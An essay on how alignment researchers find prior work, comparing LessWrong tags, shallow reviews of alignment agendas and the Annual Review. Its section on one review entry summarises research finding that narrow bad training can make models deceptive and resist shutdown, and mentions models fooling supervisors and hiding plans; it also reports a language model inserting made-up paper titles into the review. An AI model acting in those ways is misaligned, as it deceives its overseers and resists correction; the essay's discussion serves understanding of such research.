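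Software could do some of the tagging. In the discussion under Demski's post, people suggested using GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Someone gave it a list of existing tags and asked for more, and its suggestions included "Robotic Autonomy". A fair test would have given it several posts with their tags and then an untagged post, but nobody in the discussion had tried this. Models have improved a lot since then, so it would be worth trying now. Another commenter recommended older statistical methods, tuned until they reproduced the tags that people had already chosen. One team member had reservations about letting a model decide how to divide up the field of alignment, but these apply less to a model that only assigns existing tags.

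Neither people nor software can tag work that isn't on the site. One user noted that the group rationality tag lacked what was probably the main article on the subject, because its author had published it elsewhere. Taggers can get round this by making a link post or listing the article in the tag page's description. But when a user asked in 2020 how to add references to a wiki page, a team member said the site had no particular way of handling them and suggested adding a link, ideally with a paragraph on why it was relevant. Wiki editors can therefore leave out the explanation of relevance that a related-work section needs.

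There appear to be no published figures on how many people use tag pages, how often editors update them, or what share of current posts have a specific tag. The team said the old wiki still had about 2,000 page views a day when it moved, but page views don't show what readers did there. A team member said he hesitated to show view counts on posts because the most viewed post at the time had 4 karma and its readers came mainly during the American college application season.

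The evidence on use therefore comes from individuals. One LessWrong user wrote in 2020 that tags let him find posts he previously had no way of reaching. An EA Forum member found tags immensely useful for learning about a subject, but often spent hours guessing search terms to find relevant posts that nobody had tagged.

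## The case for regular surveys of alignment agendas

Agenda surveys can include academic papers that LessWrong's taggers can't tag. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, by Gavin Leech and co-authors, made the case for such a survey in 2023. It argued that existing maps of alignment research were mostly too old and that the field had "nearly no ratchet". People had no shared record of who was doing what, which projects people had abandoned and why, and which had only changed names. The review was partly meant for readers who had just read a post with a surprising insight and wanted to know who else was working on it. An author starting a related-work section needs much the same information.

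A survey also spares people from repeating one another's reading. For the 2025 edition, the team collected about 3,300 candidate links. Sorting them at one minute each would take 55 hours, and hardly anyone would do that before writing a forum post. The team also found that some academics write about "steerability" where forum authors write about alignment, so they searched for both terms.

The survey's entry on natural abstractions could have helped with the gap in Wentworth's work. In the 2025 edition's entry, Arb Research, the consultancy that runs the project, refers readers to feature universality (whether different networks learn the same features) and the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. Both are topics in machine-learning research on nearly the same question as Wentworth's. An author can learn from the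 entry that this research exists, but the entry only names the topics, so she still has to work out how they bear on her result.

### Donors, ideas and catalogues

Compilers have written surveys for different readers, and the intended reader largely determines how useful a survey is to an author.

Larks, a forum user, wrote yearly reviews for donors and likened the job to a securities analyst's. The 2018 review compared each organisation's research with its budget and estimated how long its reserves would last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, had about a year and a half of expenses in reserve and planned to spend around $4.8 million in 2019. Sorting the work by organisation suits donors, but an author with a narrow question has to check every organisation's section.

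Larks did read the research closely, though. The same review summarises Yudkowsky's objections to iterated amplification: combining many copies of an aligned system may not preserve alignment, any loss would multiply at each round, some problems need one long chain of thought, and the method needs too much human input to be fast enough. An author proposing a variant could check it against these objections.

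Larks was less forthcoming about bad papers. In the 2018 review, Larks wrote that scientists usually ignore weak work, which is polite but leaves every reader to discover the weakness separately. Several times, people Larks respected had argued persuasively that an admired piece of work was very bad, and Larks had heard their opinion only by chance. Larks still mostly followed the convention and did not single out weak papers. If other compilers do the same, an author can infer very little from a survey that doesn't mention a paper's faults.

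Surveys of ideas are for people who want to understand why researchers do what they do. Rohin Shah's "AI Alignment 2018-19 Review" covers two years of work by topic. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, Nanda calls that review excellent but sorts research by motivation instead. Some researchers start from a particular way AI could cause a catastrophe, some from a plan for building safe AI, and some from work that looks useful in many scenarios. Others try to clarify basic concepts or bring more people into the field. Nanda spent about 20 hours on the overview and showed it to about 20 people.

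This arrangement helps with the part of a paper that explains why the result matters. Nanda also points out that researchers with very different motives may agree on how to pursue interpretability, so the closest prior work could be by someone whose reasons the author rejects. But he links to his favourite examples in each area, which may not include that work.

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland organized their 2022 survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by research group. Their table lists the problem each group works on, its approach and its size. For Truthful AI, it lists deception as the problem, standards and datasets for measuring truthfulness as the approach, and a staff of about ten. They also listed six earlier overviews, including those by Larks and Nanda.

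The shallow reviews by Leech and his co-authors are catalogues that list as many active agendas as the compilers could find, with little detail on each. The 2023 review had about 200 links. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, by technicalities (Leech's username), Stag and three colleagues, has about 300, and each entry took them roughly an hour. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has about 800, and each entry took about two hours. Its compilers attribute the increase in links to both growth in the field and a more thorough search. Catalogues are the most promising kind of survey for an author checking whether a result is new, because their compilers try to include everything relevant.

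### How the team compiled the 2025 review

The review covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 safety researchers. They added all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts tagged "AI", link collections by several other people, conference pages, and whatever they had come across in a year of reading Twitter. Because they used the "AI" tag, they relied partly on LessWrong's taggers.

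When the team had about 300 links and the list was growing fast, they wrote software to collect more. A language model filtered the candidates for relevance and assigned each to an agenda. Although the team gave it one simple task at a time and checked the results, it still left out whole groups of relevant work. The team then went through a list the model had only lightly filtered and reclassified the papers by hand. They also asked a model to redesign the categories based on the papers themselves, but weren't happy with the results.

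The methods section gives two sets of totals. One has more than 3,000 links collected and about 800 kept, and the other has more than 2,000 collected and about 700 kept. The lower figures may come from an earlier stage. By either count, the compilers left out roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of what they found. They published the full list of candidates with their code, so an author who suspects an omission can also search the rejected links.

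Team members divided about 70 agendas among themselves and spent two hours on each, or about 140 hours in total. Entries averaged eleven links, so a compiler had around ten minutes for each work, enough to read an abstract and decide where a paper belongs, but usually not to check its result. Ten friends reviewed the roughly 80-page draft, and the team then asked 50 researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best.

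The compilers say they excluded policy, misuse and security, among other subjects, and used only public information. They tried to include early-stage work but admit that they mostly caught work on problems that people already know how to write papers about. They warn that a paper's absence isn't strong evidence that it is irrelevant, so an author who finds no predecessor in the review can't conclude that none exists.

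### One entry, line by line

Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. The review's entry on it has these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Summary | Training on one narrow antisocial task can lead to deception, harmful advice and resistance to shutdown |
| Theory of change | Predict, detect and prevent this; find and preserve whatever links the model's good behaviours |
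| General approach | Behaviorist science |
| Target case | Pessimistic |
| Orthodox problems | Goals misgeneralize; a superintelligence can fool its supervisors |
| See also | Auditing real models; pragmatic interpretability |
| Some names | Nine researchers and the group Truthful AI |
| Critiques | Two titles |
| Funded by | Coefficient Giving, over $1 million |
| Estimated FTEs | 10–50 |
| Outputs | 17 titles with authors |

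A theory of change is an account of how the work is supposed to make AI safer. "Behaviorist" means that researchers study a model's inputs and outputs without looking inside it. The target case is how hard the researchers assume alignment will be. "Pessimistic" is the middle of three levels, between the optimistic case and the worst case. In the worst case, models seek power and hide their plans from the start. FTEs are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

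The "orthodox problems" come from a list of 13 by the researcher known as davidad. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the review's website, counts the agendas under each. An author can use it to find people attacking the same problem by other methods, but the common labels don't narrow the search much, since 29 agendas fall under misgeneralized goals and 26 under fooling supervisors. The review lists no agendas for the possibility that any sufficient plan would be too complex for people to understand.

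The entry could help the lock-picking researcher, who may not have connected her problem to this work. Narrow training had broad effects on her model too, although it made the model too cautious rather than harmful. Among the 17 outputs she would see "Selective Generalization: Improving Capabilities While Maintaining Alignment", which might contain a remedy. She would also find the names of people who could tell her about unpublished attempts. The compilers say one purpose of the review is to help readers find someone to ask for "actual information".

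### What the author still has to do

She has to read these papers before she can compare her result with them. A title such as "Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment" states a claim, but the entry doesn't include which models the author tested, how large the effect was or whether anyone has repeated it. The title of one of the two critiques, "Emergent Misalignment as Prompt Sensitivity", suggests that the effect depends heavily on how people word their questions, but she would have to read the paper to learn which of the 17 outputs it casts doubt on.

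An entry can also list apparently conflicting papers without comment. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), another entry on the website, is about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Its four outputs include "Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization" and "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight". Both may be right, because debate might help even if similar models share blind spots. The theory of change includes tracking whether such methods fail as models improve, but the entry doesn't report whether anyone has seen them fail, and it includes no critiques.

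The theory of change is sometimes too general to be useful. For example, the entries on inoculation prompting (prompting a model to misbehave mildly during training so that the habit doesn't spread) and steering (changing a model's internal activity while it runs) share one long list of assumptions, including that current models don't seem very dangerous and that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities. The list describes the outlook of a whole family of methods, so an author comparing two of them would learn more from the one-line summaries.

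The list of critiques is probably the most valuable part of each entry, since critiques are the hardest to find by searching for a topic. The entry on sparse coding, the line of work that includes sparse autoencoders, lists 44 outputs and five critiques, one of them titled "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". A newcomer who had read only the enthusiastic papers would learn from it that some researchers had tried the method on practical tasks and turned to other work. The compilers looked for critiques through LessWrong pingbacks, Google Scholar's lists of citing papers and a commercial tool for tracing links between websites. They still think their coverage is probably severely lacking, partly because few people write technical critiques.

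Deeper reviews would take far more time. A commenter on the 2023 review had written about three critical assessments of other people's agendas, and each took around 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly. At that rate, reviewing 70 agendas would take 7,000 hours, or three to four years of full-time work. The commenter argued that deep and shallow reviews serve very different purposes and that a shallow review shouldn't discourage people from writing a deep one. A related-work section falls between the two. Its author needs a detailed comparison with only the few works closest to hers, and a shallow review can help her choose them.

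### Corrections from readers

The compilers ask readers to report mistakes, and readers have found some serious ones. The worst was in the 2025 entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment. Someone from the company commented that all three listed outputs had made-up titles, although the links led to real work. The entry also listed a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which did not seem to exist. Its URL contained "example-critique", which suggested that a language model had produced a placeholder. The commenter supplied the correct titles and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

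The entry now has the three real titles and no critique. Anyone who followed the original links would have noticed the mismatch, but an author who copied the titles into her own post would have cited papers that don't exist. The error is also worrying because the team had closely watched the model's output, reviewed the links by hand and consulted dozens of researchers. When another commenter asked how much of the post AI had written, the team said they had written it all themselves and pointed to their account of how they used language models. According to that account, they used models for tasks such as extracting titles and other details from web pages and formatting the final text, and either step could have produced the false titles.

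The review also contains smaller errors. Its list of 57 outputs on attacking models to find weaknesses includes two of them twice. It credits "Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents" to Sam Marks and others in one place and to Trenton Bricken and others in another. As with any secondary source, an author should check every reference against the original before using it.

Earlier readers mostly pointed out omissions and corrected descriptions. Under the 2023 review, a researcher explained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not funded a project listed as its work. The researcher had cut back hours there to pursue the project, and the Long-Term Future Fund funded it several months later. The researcher also disagreed about which agenda it belonged to. Another commenter pointed out that the review had missed self-other overlap, a method for making models less deceptive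 by training them to represent themselves and others in similar ways. The 2025 edition lists papers on it under two agendas. An author who reads these comments can find work that the compilers overlooked.

A comment on the 2025 edition shows how hard it is to file each work in one place. The commenter thought the agenda on brain-like AI shared its motivation with a post arguing that AI systems should balance several needs, as living things do, instead of maximising one quantity. The review lists that post in a different branch, under mild optimisation. The compilers let works appear in more than one branch for this reason, but someone has to notice each connection.

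### Series that stopped

Most surveys have depended on one or two people finding the time. In the 2018 review, Larks remarked that once again nobody else seemed to have attempted the task. By 2023, Leech and his co-authors were referring to the "late Larks reviews". It isn't clear why Larks stopped. Nanda now says at the top of his document that he published part of it, abandoned the rest and considers it extremely out of date. He had started a job in interpretability while writing it, which may have left him little time. Larsen and Lifland's post describes the groups that existed in 2022, and someone reading it today can't easily tell which of them still do.

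When a series of annual surveys stops, readers lose both new entries and the compilers' memory of where ideas went when their names changed, which a successor has to rebuild. Even a continuing series can be hard to follow. In 2025 the shallow review's compilers replaced their main division between controlling and understanding models with one between treating models as black boxes and looking inside them, so an author tracing an agenda through all three editions has to find its new place each time. The compilers also keep a "graveyard" of inactive work, but in 2025 it had only two entries and didn't explain why either ended. The 2023 compilers had wanted the field to know why people abandon projects, which someone about to revive one would especially want to know.

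The shallow review has several compilers and a funder, Coefficient Giving, so it should be more likely to continue than a series written by one volunteer. But the team estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would double it in about four years. They expect that a list this detailed will eventually be too much work to compile by hand, even with help from language models. One compiler told a commenter that they were considering continuous updates instead of a yearly edition, and would discuss it "once we've recovered".

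There appears to be no 2026 edition yet, though the last two came out in December, so the next may not be due. An author searching in October 2026 has to find the previous ten months of work herself. That could be a lot in a fast-moving area, since all 17 outputs on emergent misalignment appeared within the year that the 2025 review covers.

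## The case that the review mainly rewards popular posts and insiders

Critics doubt that the Annual Review can help an author find little-known earlier work. Members can nominate only posts they have seen, which tend to be the popular ones, and established members' votes then count for more. The winners get a permanent place on Best of LessWrong, where they gain readers and links. After a few years, authors end up citing the same posts, partly because the Review picked them. No single critic seems to have made the whole argument, and some parts of it have much better support than others.

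### Nominating what people remember

There is good evidence that voters start from posts they already know. During the first Review, a member asked for a list of everything they had upvoted in 2018 so they could choose nominations from it. The nominations page now does much of this for voters.

Another member enjoyed searching the archive because it turned up ideas that should have influenced their thinking at the time but hadn't. The rules at that point asked nominators how a post had been useful to them, so these finds didn't seem to qualify, and the member wished for a separate "Under-rated of 2018". The organisers replied that they were unsure of the best process but saw particular value in checking which ideas people had used. That is a sensible test of influence, but it works badly for an author looking for prior work, because she is most likely to miss good posts that nobody has used.

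Voters also forget what they read. A commenter on *Please Critique Things for the Review!*, a January 2020 appeal for criticism, had not voted because they no longer remembered the details of most posts. They would have been voting on a general feeling, which probably reflected how much they agreed with each post. Someone replied, encouraging them to vote anyway, with a strength that matched their confidence. Many weak votes may be informative together, but they measure the impression a post left, which favors popular posts because they leave an impression on more people.

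In a February 2020 retrospective on the first Review, Raemon suggested giving each member ten random posts to evaluate. An obscure nominated post would then have been as likely to get a reader as a famous one. The team's current process has no such step.

Popularity doesn't guarantee a win, though. Raemon noted that the Review did not feature the post with the most karma in 2018, "Arbital Postmortem". He added that the team had changed the strength of votes during that year, which makes 2018 karma hard to compare. The Best of LessWrong tag page includes a 2021 post with 13 karma alongside others with more than 200. But that post links to Lars Doucet's series on Georgism, the doctrine that governments should tax land, on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, where many voters had probably read it.

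### Whose judgement counts

The Review gives established members' votes more weight. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* objects to this, arguing that status motivates most of what people do, even when they think otherwise, and distorts their view of the truth in ways that are very hard to correct. The essay also objects to the site's moderation policies, but argues that the voting system is a bigger problem.

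It is less clear whether the weights change which posts win. If newcomers and established members like the same posts, equal weights would produce much the same ranking. Anyone could check by adding up the published, unweighted votes and comparing the result with the official ranking.

Established members also write most of the reviews. Partway through the first Review, about 80% of the 32 reviewers had more than 1,000 karma, and authors reviewing their own posts had written 24 of the 82 reviews. Authors are better placed to explain how their views have changed since writing a post than to judge whether it deserves to win.

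A few people account for a disproportionate share of the posts that do well. On 1 January 2026, during the 2024 Review, four authors had posted 15 of the 50 leading posts: Joe Carlsmith five, Ryan Greenblatt four, and Sarah Constantin and Jan Kulveit three each. The list is consistent with voters favouring familiar names, as critics could argue, but also with these authors writing a lot of good posts.

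### What winning adds

LessWrong permanently displays past review winners and features them on its home page. The display plausibly brings a post many more readers and links, but so far this is conjecture.

A commenter under *Please Critique Things for the Review!* described a similar loop in ordinary karma. Readers give a well-known member more karma than they would give a stranger for the same post. The high karma leads more people to click on the post, which adds to the author's prestige. The commenter thought that almost nobody checks an author's karma total, because regulars already know the name by the time the total is large. This is one person's impression, and nobody in the discussion gave figures for how much attention a post gains by winning the Review.

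Comparing posts on either side of the cutoff at 50 is a way to measure how the winners' page affects later links. Voters rate the posts ranked 48th and 53rd about equally, but only the 48th appears on the page. If posts just above the cutoff later collect many more links than posts just below it, across several years, the page is the likely reason.

Some participants would rather the Review spread posts that people don't already know. One reviewer of a 2018 post suggested that including it might not be worthwhile if the aim was to build common knowledge, because a link from the blog Slate Star Codex had already made it fairly well known.

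Another member refused on principle to take part. They thought rational people should assess information for themselves instead of trusting curators, and that useful posts become easier to find through citations, without a vote. But citations can also favour posts that are already well known, because people cite what they have come across. A defender of the Review replied that nobody has time to check every post they cite, so a post can become highly cited despite flaws that a few hours of scrutiny would expose. This defender had begun auditing "Eternity in Six Hours", a paper tied to the often-cited Astronomical Waste argument, and knew of few people who had tried to check its claims systematically.

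### Sorting by prestige

Raemon shared some of the critics' concern. He wrote in his retrospective that voting had sometimes felt like deciding how prestigious a post should be, when he wanted to know how useful it was. He thought the results had mostly reflected truth and usefulness anyway, because true and useful posts gain prestige on LessWrong, but that the team could do better.

He also saw a conflict between choosing posts to show the outside world and rewarding posts that had changed insiders' minds. Some of the second kind were very technical or part of a long-running conversation. People had told him that alignment posts didn't quite feel as if they counted, partly because so few members could follow them. Raemon disagreed and thought the progress on alignment was enough to justify the site's existence.

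His main example of the prestige problem was a 2018 essay on social behaviour, which some voters marked down because of its author's conduct. One reviewer thought that readers would ordinarily ignore who wrote a post, but that this one tested that principle. Another set the author aside, at least for the review, and criticised the essay for giving an example before clearly defining its main concept.

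Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher whom *2018 Review* lists among the writers of the most upvoted reviews, defended voting against the essay. She thought it was mediocre, but said this was not her only reason. She had taken the question to be whether the essay belonged in a "Best of 2018", all things considered. She believed the author had written it to justify their own behaviour, and that including it would have sent a very bad message to women and other vulnerable people interested in LessWrong. She had earlier appealed to the site's reputation because she expected more people to accept that argument. She offered to vote differently next time, and suggested a parallel process in which members could raise such concerns publicly or with the moderators.

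Raemon answered that she had done nothing wrong and blamed the ballot, which combined every consideration into one vote. The team had designed it this way because the votes also decided which posts went into the book. If members had been asked to judge only a post's reasoning, some would have voted strategically to keep a post in or out, and they would have had more influence than those who followed the instructions. For the next year he wanted to separate truth, usefulness and effects on reputation, perhaps with a survey that asked about each. The ballot in recent Reviews still takes a single vote strength for each post.

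This makes a low vote total hard to interpret for an author using the Review to find prior work. Voters may have thought the post was false, true but not very useful, or unsuitable for a public collection, and the author has to read the written reviews to find out which. Kosoy did not expect the same problem with alignment posts, since she found it hard to imagine someone using AI risk to excuse personal misconduct. Raemon worried more about alignment posts because he thought the stakes were higher, and that the process would have to be fair and people would have to believe it was.

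### Ranking work across schools of thought

The retrospective also suggested a separate Alignment Review, which might cover research published outside the Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and later joined DeepMind, didn't want this. He divided the field roughly into the "MIRI-rationalist" approach (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and everyone else, though he admitted that the "MIRI-rationalist" name was uncharitable. The two groups disagreed about how to publish, what counted as good work, and how much theory was worth compared with experiments.

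Shah thought both groups' work was plausibly useful. But neither group had a good explanation of why the other's work might be useful, or expected it to be. He therefore predicted that each group's ratings of the other's papers would correlate little with the papers' actual value.

He said the Forum mostly represented the MIRI-rationalist side. CHAI had about ten graduate students, plus a few professors, research engineers and undergraduates, but only Shah and Daniel Filan took part much in the Forum. OpenAI's safety team probably had more than ten people, but only Paul Christiano took part. Richard Ngo was the only participant from DeepMind. These are one participant's estimates for early 2020, so they are weak evidence of who takes part now.

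Shah worried most about newcomers, such as someone using the Review's results to choose between CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and other groups. He wrote that a newcomer who sees fifty experts argue for a claim and one argue against it should usually believe the fifty, even if she finds the lone expert's case compelling. This rule misleads her if another fifty experts who disagree never took part. She might then be slow to change her mind, because in his experience people rarely leave the worldview they start with. He had already met people interested in CHAI's kind of research who had absorbed the other side's objections to it, and he wished they hadn't.

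Kosoy found the objection very strange. She asked why members of the MIRI-rationalist community shouldn't point one another to a DeepMind paper if they found valuable insights in it. She argued that non-experts can pick up mistaken beliefs from anything people say in public, and that the remedy is to let them weigh the arguments, including counterarguments from anyone who thinks an idea is wrong.

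Shah agreed that a list of outside papers the community liked would be mostly fine, though he predicted that the community would rarely pick any. He was more worried about rankings and reviews, because far more people would read the results of a Review than a comment under a paper, and a formal process would give those results more authority. He had counterarguments to the ideas he thought wrong, but they took a long time to present, and newcomers seldom heard the best case for both sides.

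Kosoy's list would help an author find related work, because it could lead her to a paper outside her usual reading. A ranking by people who don't expect the other school's work to be useful could discourage her from opening that paper.

Raemon replied that scientists often have to accept being judged by standards they didn't choose. Conferences reject papers, and GiveWell recommends charities according to its own goals without asking the charities to share them. Shah answered that charities should be accountable to their donors, but research on existential risk should be accountable to reality, and he did not consider the Forum's opinion a good proxy for it.

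Shah compared the proposal to letting biologists decide which physics papers get published. Raemon thought it was closer to biologists starting an odd physics journal of their own, which physicists could ignore. Shah said he did mean the first case, with every physics journal sending its submissions to biologists. At the time, nobody publicly evaluated the safety work of CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind except conferences, which judged it by the standards of ordinary AI research. The first body to offer a public evaluation would automatically gain some authority, at least among non-experts.

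### Four designs for an alignment review

Raemon had consulted only about three alignment researchers and described his ideas as early brainstorming. He set out four possibilities, which differ in whose work the Review would cover and who would judge it.

| Design | Work it would cover | Who would judge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reviews itself | Alignment Forum posts | Forum members | The most important progress may happen elsewhere |
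| New body outside the Forum | The whole field | Representatives of each school | Finding people who represent the field |
| Forum hosts, everyone takes part | The whole field | Forum members and outside researchers | Outsiders may not think it worth their time |
| Forum judges everyone | The whole field | Forum members | One school would rate another by its own standards |

Raemon preferred the third design. Researchers who dislike arguing on the internet could fill in a short survey, or join a discussion limited to a month, and so influence the Forum's view without spending much time there. He later said the second and fourth also seemed fine.

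Shah would have supported the second if its organisers could assemble a representative group, which he thought hard but possible. He doubted that the third would attract the people it needed. The only argument he expected to persuade them was that the Forum would otherwise judge their research by the wrong standards, and newcomers would misunderstand it. He thought this had already happened to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, CHAI's model of an AI that helps a person while learning what the person wants. He didn't like relying on that argument.

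Someone else had proposed giving each organisation a fixed number of votes to share among its staff. Shah pointed out that if most staff ignored the Review, he and Ngo would get a very large share of the votes, and both were closer to the MIRI-rationalist view than most of their colleagues.

Raemon also wanted to avoid an obvious ranking, even in a Review limited to one school. He suggested asking qualitative questions and putting any list of posts in random order. Prizes for the most important work could come a decade or more later, as with the Nobel Prize.

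The current Annual Review is closest to the fourth design. It accepts outside papers, but LessWrong members' votes determine the ranking. An author can therefore find outside work through it but has reason to distrust a low ranking.

### Thin reviews of leading posts

In January 2026 the organisers extended the discussion phase of the 2024 Review, partly because they wanted more in-depth reviews, especially critical ones, of the posts likely to finish in about the top ten. They had looked over the reviews written by then and thought the posts needed more thorough evaluation.

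The published list of leaders as of 1 January appears to show reviewers for only 11 of the top 50 posts, including three of the top ten. For two of the 11, the only reviewer was the post's own author. The posts without reviewers still needed a review to reach the final vote, but a short note of praise would be enough.

Besides the work involved, leading posts may be hard to criticise because they often express what many members already believe. During the first Review, a commenter argued that a critic who rejects such a post's whole worldview must also reject the community's, and would find it very difficult to do so in a way that members found believable. If that is right, the posts people most want to canonize are also the hardest to criticise effectively, and extra weeks of discussion will help only a little.

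During the 2024 Review, members also debated whether reviewers should focus on a post's strengths or its shortcomings. The organisers want authors to fix notable errors, but people, sometimes including the author, disagree about what counts as an error. The organisers therefore let disputed posts win and show the reviews beside them so that later readers can see the disagreement. The site's "Spotlight" feature shows only one line from a review of a winning post, so the organisers advised anyone whose review had at least 10 karma to put the main point in the first line.

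As early as the first Review, *Please Critique Things for the Review!* suggested that a post with some unjustified claims, such as Yudkowsky's "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization", could still go into the book if reviews pointing out those claims were included too. The organisers of a similar review on the EA Forum also consider reviews essential, because without them a post could keep benefiting from its original karma.

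A visible objection could save an author from citing a claim that someone has already answered. But a critical review needs readers' votes to reach 10 karma, and many of those readers presumably liked the post. Even if it gets them, one line can indicate that a dispute exists but can seldom explain it, so the citing author still has to open the review.

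## The case that authors' habits and reviewers' time are the obstacle

A third position is that the obstacle is authors' habits and reviewers' lack of time. A tag page that lists the closest earlier result doesn't help an author who never opens it. On this view, better tools would change little, because nobody requires authors to search for earlier work, and the people who could tell them what they missed are busy with their own research.

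### Publishing without looking

In January 2023, Habryka's post *Review AI Alignment posts* called for more reviews of alignment research. One commenter complained that a physics or biology paper with hardly any references would be unthinkable, but that such posts were standard on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, even when they proposed new theories. The sites had no norm for citing prior work and no references section. The commenter also wanted authors to cite work from outside the two forums.

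*Literature review for academic outsiders* describes a similar exchange, in which its author replied to a LessWrong user who had complained about a post's lack of scholarship. The author agreed, but said the complaint would have been more useful if it had given even a general idea of which economics literature the post had missed. The norm was to post one's own musings, and that wouldn't change unless somebody put in some effort.

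These are impressions, and apparently nobody has published a count of how many earlier works a typical forum post cites. For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. They concluded that researchers' focus on speed leaves the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter, but did not count citations per post. Somebody could do this fairly easily, since LessWrong already records pingbacks. The count should leave out authors' links to their own work. It would still overstate how much related work authors discuss, because an author can link to ten posts for definitions without comparing her result with any of them.

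*Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* gives a little evidence about what researchers read. It reports answers from 22 people in 2022, about half of whom published mainly on the Alignment Forum. One respondent ignored most posts there because they seemed to miss the core of the problem, and followed a few trusted people instead. Another got little from reading about an idea unless they had already been thinking about it. A third wanted help checking whether someone had already had the same idea "with different names for everything", and expected this to save a lot of time.

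The third respondent has the same trouble as the lock-picking researcher. Skipping a search is reasonable if it takes all afternoon and usually finds nothing. More authors would search if it took five minutes, so their habits depend partly on tools, which weakens the third position. But the 22 people who chose to answer a survey about tools probably care about tools more than most researchers do.

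### When to read, and when to stop

Even people with research training put off literature reviews. Katarina Slama had recently finished a PhD when she wrote *How to (not) do a literature review*, first published on her own site as *OpenAI Scholars* (2020). She was preparing a project proposal for an OpenAI training programme, and a few search terms on Google Scholar returned 105,000 papers. Reading one a day would have taken 288 years. She had entered 50 papers in a spreadsheet, with their main points and a usefulness rating, before she noticed that she hadn't decided what the review was for.

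She then drafted the proposal from memory and used the gaps in the draft to find specific questions to look up. She stopped at the deadline and asked readers for a better rule for when to stop. An author checking whether her result is new could perhaps stop when fresh search terms return only works she has already seen.

One reader who likes writing related-work sections advised showing the draft to colleagues, because a good peer reviewer will usually name important missing papers. Forum authors have to find those colleagues themselves.

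*Should you familiarize yourself with the literature before writing an EA Forum post?* also favours writing first. Its author suspects that posts by people who haven't read the literature are worth having, though it might be better still if they read it after drafting and revised before publishing. The essay draws an analogy with bagging, a machine-learning technique that combines models trained on different samples of the data, presumably because people who haven't all read the same things will make different mistakes. But this argument only supports delaying the reading until after the draft, not skipping it, and nothing on a forum stops an author from publishing the first draft.

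### Habryka's call for reviews

In academic publishing, referees catch some of what authors miss. Habryka wanted to know whether the Annual Review could do something similar for alignment. Many people, including Shah and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had told him that the field needed more of a review process. He had hesitated to create an official one because researchers in such a young field lack shared standards of quality and he didn't have time to run it properly. Members had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021, and he asked for fairly thorough reviews of the ten leading ones. He expected people to read these posts for years and perhaps base new research on them.

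Shah replied that he had often complained about confused alignment work and about authors who stated points without arguing for them. He doubted that reviews would help, because reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, which seemed unlikely to him. He also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, though he would find comments on the details more useful. Shlegeris said he felt the same way about an Alignment Forum review.

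A commenter proposed splitting each review into separate sections on the work's importance and its details. Shah answered that academic reviewers already cover both but put most of their effort into the details. On importance, they typically just confirm that the paper addresses a problem the field cares about and doesn't repeat what others have said. Even this brief check for repetition gives academic authors a reason to write a related-work section. Shah predicted that forum reviewers would be weak on details, partly because typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the papers.

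A member of the LessWrong team thought this attitude was self-defeating, because Shah and Shlegeris presumably reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, so their reviews should be worth having even if few other people wrote any. Shah pointed out that he did write reviews. He had commented in detail on several posts in the previous six months and gave private feedback on papers. He said that making that feedback public would take maybe ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.

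This is one busy researcher's guess, and he wasn't certain that public reviews were a bad use of time. He suspected that the reviews he had already written were of little use to anyone except the posts' authors, but said he would be interested to see someone measure their value.

Private feedback can help authors find some prior work. If a colleague mentions an earlier result before publication, the author can cite it, and readers benefit without seeing the feedback. But this helps people who already know the right colleagues. One respondent to the 2022 survey valued discussing ideas most but spent less than 2% of their time on it because they lacked a network.

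### Different mistakes and known controversies

Another commenter thought Shah had set the bar too high, since reviewers only have to make different mistakes from authors, not fewer. Shah agreed that he had overstated his point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems.

The reply is more convincing for missing citations than for bad arguments. A reviewer can notice an omitted predecessor just by having read something the author hasn't. A graduate student who couldn't improve the lock-picking experiment could still recognise it from a post she read two years ago. She could report this in a sentence, in far less than thirty hours.

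The team member also argued that the field should know if people disagree about the highest-rated posts, and that the site could publish those posts with short notes from researchers who thought they were mistaken. Shah answered that everyone already knew the field was divided, and that people might agree on work only within a small group, such as those working on debate. He saw more value in marking which technical claims people dispute, because researchers often accept a post's technical claims but disagree about whether it makes progress on alignment.

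The team member's notes would help newcomers, who don't already know what is controversial. An author deciding whether to build on a result would find Shah's version more useful, because even if she learns that half the field thinks her subject is a dead end, she still doesn't know whether the theorem she wants to use is correct.

The team member was unsure whether long reviews were worth the effort, but suggested that detailed ones might be most useful soon after publication and broad ones a couple of years later. If so, the Annual Review comes at a bad time for catching missing citations. By then the author has finished the project, and other people may have repeated the omission in their own work.

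### Three researchers try peer review

Some evidence on Shah's prediction already existed. In February 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to review Alignment Forum posts in depth. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), Shimi says that he normally commented only on posts close to his own research, and that this was quite different from good peer review. The project was unofficial, but the LessWrong team supported it. The three wanted to ask authors and readers which reviews had helped, then write guidelines that an official process could use.

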